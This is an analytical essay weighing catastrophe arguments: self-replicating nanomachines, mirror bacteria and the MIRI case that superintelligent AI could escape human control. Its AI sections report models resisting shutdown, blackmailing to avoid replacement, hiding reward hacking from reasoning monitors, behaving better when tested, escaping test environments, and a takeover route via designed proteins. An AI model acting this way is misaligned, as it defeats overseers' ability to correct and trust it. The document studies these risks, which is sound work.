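Freitas preferred defenders that cannot replicate, so a single faulty one that attacked healthy cells would do little damage and leave no copies. A fault shared by all the defenders would be far worse. Machines that can inspect every plant and animal cell in a year could perhaps destroy those cells in about the same time if someone changed their instructions, and most plants and animals would die much sooner. Jacobstein accepts that sophisticated attackers could turn an artificial immune system against itself, and recommends several layers of security. The defenders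 would also have to move, survive and follow instructions outdoors, so their designers would already have solved part of the problem of building a replicator.

### The Foresight guidelines

In February 1999, Drexler, Merkle, Jacobstein and others met in Monterey, California, to draft voluntary safety rules for molecular nanotechnology. They took as their precedent the guidelines that biologists had accepted in the 1970s for recombinant DNA research. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle list several ways to ensure this. A replicator could depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, and designers could program it to stop working on a certain date.

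The 2004 version turns the rules into scorecards on which developers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5. It also asks designers of manufacturing systems to use no self-replicating machines. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the machinery and instructions to build another like itself. The definition does not mention finding food or energy, so a nanofactory with its own plans on board could meet it although it could not survive outdoors. A law based on this definition might ban safe factories unless it covered only devices that can also find their own food or energy.

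The guidelines are best suited to preventing accidents by responsible developers, which were already unlikely. Jacobstein acknowledges that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most such rules, and that groups other than governments may never sign an agreement. A ban that was 99.99 per cent effective could still leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. The guidelines offer even less protection against an arms race. Jacobstein expects military uses to include high-performance aerospace vehicles and cheap precision munitions. The guidelines do not endorse any particular treaty to deal with the security risks.

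## What living replicators show about artificial ones

Bacteria are natural autonomous replicators, and *E. coli* can copy itself in 20 minutes under good conditions. If one cell weighing a trillionth of a gram kept doubling at that rate, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours, not much longer than the replicators in Drexler's bottle would take. Although bacteria have existed for more than three billion years, Bar-On and colleagues estimate that they contain only about an eighth of the carbon in living things.

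Sceptics infer that artificial replicators would do no better than living ones. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* argues that assemblers would face the same limits as bacteria, which cannot travel far unless something carries them and which run out of raw material. The point about travel is weak, because bacteria have been carried almost everywhere on Earth. Evidence from the ocean makes the point about raw material much stronger. Across roughly a third of the ocean, algae have enough of most nutrients but too little iron. When researchers added iron to some of these waters, the algae multiplied within days, then declined when the iron ran out.

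Living things also limit one another. Viruses kill about a fifth of the ocean's microbes every day, larger cells eat many of the rest, and competitors release poisons. Versatility also tends to slow growth, because a cell equipped to digest everything has to build and copy all that equipment. Specialists therefore tend to outgrow it wherever one food is plentiful.

An artificial replicator would face only some of these limits. It would need energy and the right elements, and versatility would involve trade-offs, as it does for a cell. But viruses infect bacteria by attaching to particular molecules on their surface, and no virus has evolved to attach to a diamond shell. The history of bacteria is therefore good evidence that an artificial replicator could not sustain its fastest growth for long, but weaker evidence that its population would settle at a harmless size.

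### What evolution could not try

Natural selection can reach a design only through a series of workable steps, so a design's absence from nature does not prove that engineers could not build it.

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*, which began in 1988, shows how slowly evolution can find an improvement. His flasks contained a little glucose and much more citrate, which this species normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. One of his twelve populations began to use the citrate after about 31,500 generations, or some 15 years, while the other eleven still did not. But life has had far longer than 15 years to evolve, and the Earth has roughly 10^30 bacteria, so evolution has probably found most of the easy improvements to a cell already. A much better replicator would have to be very different from a cell, and its engineers would then have no working example to copy.

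New forms of life have transformed the planet before. The ancestors of cyanobacteria acquired a kind of photosynthesis that uses water, which is far more plentiful than the substances earlier photosynthesisers used. Splitting water releases oxygen, which began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. The oxygen poisoned many existing microbes, turned dissolved iron in the sea to rust, and may have set off an ice age by removing methane that kept the planet warm. Much later, plants spread over the land, and they now hold about four fifths of the carbon in living things.

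These takeovers lasted millions of years, and other life survived them. They also succeeded by using a resource that almost nothing else used, whereas grey goo would feed on living matter, for which many organisms already compete. Freitas's solar-powered grey dust and grey lichen are more like these precedents.

Organisms with no new chemistry have caused faster disasters. In the first half of the twentieth century, a fungus from Asia killed some four billion American chestnut trees, which had never been exposed to it and had little resistance.

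### Comparing nanomachines with cells

In a 2023 post called *Grey goo is unlikely*, the blogger bhauth went through the ways in which nanomachines might improve on life. By "nanobots" the post means microscopic self-replicating machines that work differently from all living things and are superior because of it. These are some of the proposed differences and the objections to them:

| Proposed difference | Objection |
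|---|---|
| Metal parts | In air or water, newly added atoms of most metals turn into oxide, and tiny metal objects corrode quickly |
| Parts made of rare elements | The machine could not find enough of them to copy itself |
| Electric motors | Magnetic motors work badly at this size, and the best alternative, moving ions, resembles what cells use |
| A dry or empty interior | Parts would stick together, gas would leak in, and pumping it out would take too much energy |
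| High working temperatures | Catalysts flexible enough to control reactions fall apart well below 200°C |
| A diamond shell | Making diamond this way needs a vacuum and extremely reactive ingredients, and the machine could not reopen the shell to divide |
| Carrying molecules instead of letting them drift | This uses a lot of energy, and cells already do it for large cargo |
| Putting successive reactions side by side | Cells already do this where it helps |

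The most important objection is to mechanosynthesis, the use of an arm to place molecules. The arm needs energy and a supply of reactive ingredients. To make those from natural food, bhauth argues, a machine needs catalysts that grip particular molecules, change shape and let go, as enzymes do. Enzymes at ordinary temperatures shake too violently for an arm to use them as precise tools. The machine would therefore need enzymes and the equipment to make them, which amounts to most of a cell, and the arms would be useful only for building more arms.

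The part about food is the strongest, because it concerns the digestive equipment that Freitas left out of his figure of 70 million atoms. The part about precise tools is overstated, since researchers in the Canadian experiments placed carbon atoms without anything like an enzyme, although only in a very cold vacuum.

Some readers objected that the post considers only one solution to each problem and then finds fault with it. For instance, pumping molecular fuel into a vacuum chamber is difficult, but a machine could send in electricity or mechanical power instead. In a long reply to bhauth, one reader accepted that the physical obstacles were real but was wary of assuming that nobody could overcome them. The same reader suggested hybrids that use biological methods for some jobs and rigid machinery for others, and added that malicious people could already do plenty of harm with ordinary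 bacteria. Another reader thought biology might remain the best way to multiply and to consume living matter, while dry machinery made products that biology cannot.

That last answer concedes much of the case against grey goo as Drexler and Freitas described it. But the post is about whether a machine could be superior to a cell, and a replicator only as good as a cell might still be dangerous if nothing could eat it. When someone asked whether mirror-image life showed that evolution had left designs untried, bhauth replied that it would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary life, though perhaps harder for immune systems to deal with. Bhauth was not very worried about it but saw no real benefit in making it.

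### Replicators in the laboratory

The artificial replicators built so far are much less independent than bacteria. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce reported two RNA molecules that each assemble the other. Their numbers doubled about once an hour and could keep doubling as long as the experimenters supplied four ready-made pieces of RNA. Feng Zhou's DNA robot also depends on ready-made pieces.

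"Xenobots" are clusters of a few thousand frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues put some in a dish with loose frog cells. The clusters pushed the cells into heaps, and the larger heaps developed into swimming clusters that could do the same. This usually stopped after a round or two. A computer search then found a better shape, resembling Pac-Man, which extended it to as many as four rounds. Xenobots cannot feed, so they live on yolk stored in their cells, and somebody has to keep supplying the loose cells. In all these cases, people or living frogs have done the difficult step of turning food into parts.

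### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, such as right-handed sugars in DNA and left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which every such molecule had the opposite form. Nobody has made one, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because a cell cannot reverse all its molecules in small steps.

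In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal Science, alongside a technical report of 299 pages. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics. Some had even hoped to create such cells themselves. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Left to itself, a mirror bacterium would work as well as the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and many environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough of these.
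2. Bacteria often get through small gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them.
3. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that alert the rest of the immune system, and they did not reliably provoke antibodies.
4. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Many predators and natural antibiotics might also fail against them.
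5. Mirror bacteria might therefore persist in soil and water, spread around the world and go on infecting people, animals and plants.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", but they gave no probability. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, warns that the bacteria might drive vulnerable species to extinction, and that losing certain species could disrupt whole ecosystems. Doctors might be able to treat some patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Engineers could make the cells depend on an artificial nutrient, much as the Foresight guidelines suggest for nanomachines. Adamala and colleagues did not think this safe enough, because the cells might evolve to survive without the nutrient or somebody might remove the dependence.

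### Untested steps and dissenters

The least certain part of the argument concerns the immune system. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh and one of the 38, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Hand changed his mind after looking at the earlier stages of the immune response. The cells that detect and seize invaders rely on handed molecules, so they may never trigger the later stages.

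Other defences depend less on handedness. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) lists some antimicrobial peptides and one branch of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes. *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025) adds the reactive forms of oxygen that immune cells use to damage microbes, although these defences might act more slowly. Nobody knows how well immune cells could swallow and digest a mirror bacterium. Critics also point out that some sugar chains on natural microbes come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognise both.

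Predators may be less helpless against mirror organisms than the warning suggests. The post *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation* cites research on natural bacteria that can break down mirror-image glucose. One reader replied that the technical report had already considered both predation and the use of opposite-handed nutrients. Living on mirror cells would require much more than digesting one mirror sugar. Natural microbes might get better at digesting mirror cells if these became a common food, but nobody knows whether that would take years or millennia.

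Some specialists reject the warning or its urgency. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science, and opposes a broad moratorium that would also stop useful early research. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts that anyone will make mirror organisms soon or that they would be a threat, and ranks them "about position 382" among dangers to humanity. But he also says the risk is very difficult to assess because so much is unknown, which makes his ranking hard to support. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says in Gizmodo's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether such cells would be viable or competitive outside controlled conditions. The technology's distance is a reason for patience, but it does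 not affect whether the cells would be dangerous once they existed.

### What institutions have done

The US government funded research towards mirror cells as recently as 2019. The Congressional Research Service (2025) identifies two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work that included plans to "safely deploy" the cells. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning now believe nobody is actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

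A statement from a 2025 conference at Asilomar, California, says that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that by April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an appeal for rules to prevent its creation. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before the technology becomes possible.

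None of these decisions amounts to a binding ban. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes possible catastrophic harm and few foreseeable benefits, but does not announce a ban. A US National Academies workshop in September 2025 reached no consensus. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records participants' views that important evidence is missing and that it is too early to settle on specific measures. Scientists also disagree about whether restrictions should cover building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Some would forbid it, while Zhu and others want to use mirror ribosomes to produce medicines.

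### Why this warning persuaded specialists

Freitas had to assume the basic properties of his replicators, such as how fast they replicate and what they consume. For a mirror bacterium, biologists can infer most of these properties from ordinary bacteria, because a reflected molecule behaves the same way when everything around it is reflected too. The main disagreement is therefore about how natural organisms would respond to mirror bacteria, and immunologists and ecologists have studied similar questions for decades.

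Researchers can also test parts of the argument without making a mirror cell. Mirror proteins already exist, so a laboratory can expose immune cells to them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, used computer simulations to check existing antibiotics and found few that would be likely to work against mirror cells. It has also listed safe experiments on immunity. Researchers can test less of the grey goo argument this way. They can check whether a tool places carbon on silicon, but they can't test whether a replicator could digest a leaf, because nobody has the machinery it would use.

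Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his concerns about mirror cells to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022, hoping to hear what he had missed. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who could not reassure him either. From late 2023 a larger group set out to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat. By contrast, chemists and physicists argued with Drexler mostly about whether his machines were possible, so few specialists examined what the machines would do in a forest or a lung.

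The process was not entirely neutral. Open Philanthropy, which had investigated atomically precise manufacturing in 2015, began funding Esvelt's work on biosecurity in 2019. Now called Coefficient Giving, it also helps fund the main organisation working on mirror life. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that much of the recent campaign has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. Specialists who were not persuaded were also unlikely to sign the warning. These are reasons to want independent experiments, but funding does not easily explain why scientists who had wanted to build mirror cells gave up that goal.

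If the warning is right, it weakens the argument from bacteria, because a replicator no faster or more versatile than a microbe could still do enormous damage if its natural enemies could no longer stop it. The warning does not support Freitas's timescales, since mirror bacteria would also run short of food. But an infection can kill its victim without turning much of it into copies of itself, as the chestnut fungus did. Limits on heat and scarce elements, which would slow a machine that consumed the biosphere, would give far less protection against one that killed in this way.

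## The argument that superintelligent machines could end human control

Grey goo would not need intelligence, because simple machines could destroy life just by multiplying. The best-known form of the machine claim is about machines that plan better than people do. It combines premises M1 and M2 and has four steps:

1. AI will come to exceed people across most tasks.
2. The people who build it may be unable to give it the goals they intend.
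3. Most goals give a system reasons to keep running and to acquire resources.
4. A capable enough system could overcome human resistance.

The first step of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

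Later writers concentrated on that proviso. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not in itself make a machine kind. He also argued that very different goals lead to many of the same intermediate aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, from the same year, is a much shorter version.

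The four steps above are worded with "may" and "could", so they show only that there is a risk. MIRI defends a stronger version, in which a superintelligence would very likely have the wrong goals and human extinction is the expected result of building one with anything like today's methods. Evidence can be good enough to support the weaker version but far from enough to support MIRI's.

### Whether AI will exceed people at most tasks

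MIRI argues that computers rarely stop at the human level once they can do a task at all. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can add more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains.

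Go is a favourable example because a computer can play millions of games against itself and know for certain who won each one. Nobody can run a hospital millions of times to see what works. This difference is central to the best-developed objection, which appears in *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in April 2025.

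Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. But they expect its effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because people must turn each advance into products and then reorganise their work around them. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how much they could learn on real roads. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-authored a paper, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), which proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

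The forecasting group AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive within months, so the delay with cars must come from how much data present systems need. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But once one machine has learned to drive, engineers can copy what it has learned to other cars. The group also argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that the most important of them are AI companies, which face little regulation and know their own products well.

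The second reply is the important one. Slow adoption by hospitals would delay many of AI's benefits and harms, but it would not stop a company from building a superintelligence. The evidence from 2026 on how close companies are to building one is mixed. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) recounts that in July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the break-ins happened in May and that Google confirmed them in September after a newspaper investigation. Few people have the skills to carry out such break-ins. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published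 in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved, so Good's loop, in which machines design better machines without help, was not yet running at Google.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. Intelligence has many dimensions, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. The AI Futures Project replies that size has many dimensions too, and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The comparison with people who use AI is harder to dismiss, but it works only while those people contribute something. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves. They predict that few real-world tasks will turn out like chess, although mathematical research is beginning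 to look more like it than they expected. They also make two more specific, testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

### Whether developers can choose a system's goals

A modern AI system acquires its goals through training rather than having programmers write them in. Programmers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and give it tasks. A training program scores the results and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After enough repetitions, the network does the tasks well. But many different arrangements of the numbers could earn the same score, and programmers cannot tell from the score which one the training has produced.

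MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. "Outer alignment" means choosing a score that captures what people really want. "Inner alignment" means producing a system that pursues this aim, rather than something that merely coincided with high scores during training. MIRI considers the second problem more fundamental and illustrates it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people evolved tastes for things like sugar and fat rather than a single-minded desire for descendants. Those tastes helped them reproduce until people invented junk food.

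The analogy shows that a simple target can produce a mind with other aims. It is weaker as a forecast, because nobody was checking and correcting the results of evolution, whereas developers test a system repeatedly and retrain it when they dislike what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of correction. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. They think organisations will let a system make important decisions only after it has behaved sensibly in less important ones.

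This is a good answer to the fear of machines that take every instruction literally. It works less well against a system that behaves well only while it is weak or under observation, which would pass every early test. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. The first real test would come when a superintelligence could take over, and MIRI thinks developers would have to pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that investigators can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help.

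People also disagree about how long investigators would have. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that MIRI relies heavily on a very fast transition to superintelligence. The commenter thought that three years of working with systems close to human ability would make the likelihood of a takeover much more complicated to judge, because developers would have time to make survivable mistakes and capable machines to help with the research. MIRI had already argued that using unaligned systems to do alignment research is unsound, because nobody could be sure of the results.

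In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes bad behaviour from a model. They trained models to write safe computer code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. The experiment shows that harmful behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it develops by itself, because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way.

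A Google training run bears more directly on that question. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for "reward hacking", or scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require, accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. The details come from Google's technical report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

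During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

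The figures of 11.2 and 36.4 per cent are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. This supports MIRI's warning that penalising dangerous-looking thoughts during training can drive them "underground". Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

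The result does not show that the model meant to hide anything. Training favoured reasoning without certain words, and the model learned to produce it. Taking a shortcut on a test problem is also very different from planning to seize power. Google's researchers found the shortcuts that the reasoning left out by comparing it with the solutions, which is the sort of engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. This worked because the researchers could recognise a shortcut, which would be harder if the solutions were too complicated for people to check.

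### Whether most goals lead to conflict with people

Suppose a system's future could end in ten ways, and switching it off leads to only one of them. If its goal is a random ranking of the ten, there is a 90% chance that its preferred outcome requires it to stay on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible goals is to avoid being switched off and to keep options open.

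The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. If people are about to replace a system's goal A with goal B, the system will usually rate the future after the change as worse, because it still plans by goal A. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any aim, so a planner has reasons to acquire them too. None of this requires a survival instinct or a love of power. The earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that machines would not automatically acquire either a lust for power or a human sense of fairness or compassion.

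Turner's theorem counts possible goals, however, and developers do not choose goals at random. It also concerns systems that find the best possible strategy, which real systems do not. Most people have goals that more money and power would serve, yet very few attempt a coup, because they have other values and expect to fail. Developers can also set limited goals, such as finishing a report by Friday, and taking over a power station would be a poor way to achieve them.

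MIRI answers that customers want systems that can carry out long projects, and that succeeding at them is "essentially the same thing" as pursuing a goal persistently. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which pursues a win relentlessly and changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes. But Stockfish is also a counterexample, because it never tries to stop its owner from closing the program. Its calculations cover only the chessboard, whereas a general system that managed a company's projects would have to take people into account, including people who might cancel the work. Neither side has shown whether training can produce a system that works around every obstacle except an instruction to stop.

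Tests of existing models show that the problem can occur. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Training had rewarded the model for solving problems, so an unclear instruction may explain most of the 79 cases, but the seven are harder to explain that way. The results fit the third premise even if the model interfered only to finish its task.

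In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. In one version, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it, and it had private information it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure does not measure how often a model would behave like this in an ordinary office. When they asked Claude to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it decided the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it decided the situation was a test.

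Newer systems have done better on some tests. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Better training may explain such results, but Claude's two rates suggest that a model may instead behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

This makes good behaviour hard to interpret and MIRI's position hard to refute. If bad results confirm the danger and good ones may only reflect concealment, no test of behaviour could count against the position. Researchers might still find evidence against it by examining a model's internal workings or measuring how training changes its behaviour. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait, including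 a misaligned one, more common. They note that discussion of this question currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. If their method works on larger systems, it could help show whether power-seeking is a likely product of training or only one of many possible ones.

### Whether a superintelligence could prevail

MIRI asks people to imagine superintelligent machines as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as humans. In a week, they could do about 200 years of thinking. MIRI expects they would win a conflict with humans for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

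MIRI describes the result as 200 years of scientific progress a week, but concedes that experiments would slow such a nation down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It replies that fast thinkers would work like the engineers who design space probes, running many cheap simulations before each expensive test. They would also prefer very small machines, which can work and be tested faster. Simulation helps most where people know the underlying laws well and can calculate with them, and less with questions such as how a government would react to a threat, which an attacker would also need to answer.

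One objection is that a superintelligence would have no reason to fight, because it could gain more by trading. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, when each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. MIRI answers that the law only compares trading with not trading, and doesn't cover taking what the other side has. People did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived. If the land and energy that keep a person alive would produce more for the machines than that person's work is worth to them, trade gives them no reason to leave those resources alone.

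Narayanan and Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument. They distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that a highly capable system has little power without access to money, weapons or laboratories, and that people decide what access to give it. They note that engineers already limit the harm from unreliable machines by monitoring for unusual behaviour, installing circuit breakers that stop a process automatically, and giving each program only the permissions its task requires. Better protection for power grids and computer networks would help against both misaligned systems and human attackers. They also expect careless companies to do worse in the market. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and the most success, while the more reckless Cruise and Uber dropped out.

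Their confidence depends partly on the earlier claim that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. If that claim is wrong, a system might persuade its operators to give it more access, or find weaknesses in its restrictions that nobody had noticed. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable before acting against anyone. Owners also face commercial pressure to grant access, because a system that can't do anything is worth little to them.

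The AI Futures Project gives an example in which carelessness did not hurt a company commercially. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse. Its owners briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. Around the same time, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including the one that makes Grok. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious gap, because armies control weapons and may need systems that act faster than a person can approve their actions.

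The break-ins of 2026 are evidence for both sides. They happened during security tests at companies with more experience of these systems than almost anyone, so confinement by experts can fail. But the systems were carrying out attacks as part of the tests and went beyond the intended targets. Klare takes OpenAI's case as a sign that AI will pursue its own interests, but the case does not show this. The people in charge also regained control, so the losses were bounded, in the terms of *The Loss of Control Playbook*. These small failures cannot settle the dispute over whether people could recover from a similar failure by a much more capable system. Google publicly confirmed Gemini's break-ins four months after they happened, which suggests that outsiders may learn from such failures slowly.

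Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements ruled out an impact. This uncertainty is a reason to do more research, but it does not make the risk small. By Bostrom's definition, a danger that nobody can yet rule out is still an existential risk. MIRI also fears that the decisive measurement for AI would be the catastrophe itself, whereas astronomers could measure the asteroid's path safely.

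### The dispute of autumn 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his statement that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, responded that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, but that the company was trying its best. Both considered the danger serious, but they disagreed about whether a company that believed this could act responsibly while it kept building AI.

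Politicians soon joined the debate. Klare reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for an agreement with China to ban superintelligent AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to be able to disable their systems quickly. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax".

A switch of this kind would be useful in incidents like those of 2026. If the third and fourth premises are right, it would be least dependable with the most capable systems, because they would have both reasons to avoid being switched off and the ability to do so. MIRI also calls for an "off switch", but uses the term for the legal and technical means to halt the development of advanced AI worldwide before anyone builds a superintelligence.

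Some security specialists reject the whole argument. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He said the arguments "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. He also suggested that the leading laboratories find them tempting because they help with recruitment.

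Companies may well benefit from describing their products as powerful enough to end the world. That is a reason to discount what they say about themselves, but it does not identify a false premise in the argument. Marketing also does not explain why Good made part of the argument in 1965, before the industry existed, or why MIRI wants to stop the industry's central project, and it is hard to explain Coxon's decision to give up his job that way.

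The remark about science fiction reflects a better objection, which is that it is hard to explain step by step how AI would cause human extinction. Security researchers are used to describing attacks this way, so that others can check whether each step would work and how to block it. Coxon admitted that he could not easily do this for extinction. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote, adding that he needed to work on it. The scenarios in the Associated Press report, such as nuclear war and engineered disease, mostly involve people using AI against other people, which many researchers consider the more realistic danger.

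MIRI's reply uses chess again. Someone who plays Stockfish can be certain of losing without being able to predict its moves, because predicting them would require playing as well as Stockfish does. This explains why a sound argument might lack details. But people know from thousands of games under fixed rules that Stockfish wins, and there is no such record for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal forces, while a machine that starts with little access to the physical world might be in a position that no player could win.

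The lack of detail also makes the argument harder to correct. Freitas gave figures for his replicators' size, speed and heat, so other people could find his mistakes, which they can't do for an attack that no one has described. But proponents have described a few specific routes that critics can examine. In one of the oldest, a superintelligence would design and build molecular machines.

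## Whether a superintelligence could build its own nanotechnology

Yudkowsky described this route more than a decade ago. In his 2022 version, a superintelligence with an internet connection designs some proteins and gets people to make them without revealing their purpose. The proteins assemble into a primitive factory, which builds stronger machines that no living thing could make. These machines, which Yudkowsky called "diamondoid bacteria", would run on sunlight, copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air, and kill everyone before people knew they were in a conflict.

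The machines resemble the solar-powered replicators of Freitas's grey dust scenario, but people would not have to invent them, because a superintelligence might do the engineering that premises N1 and N2 require. It might also have its own reasons to release them, so N4 would no longer depend on human malice or carelessness. The machines would give the superintelligence a way to prevail over people, which is the second half of premise M2.

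### A lower bound has to be reachable

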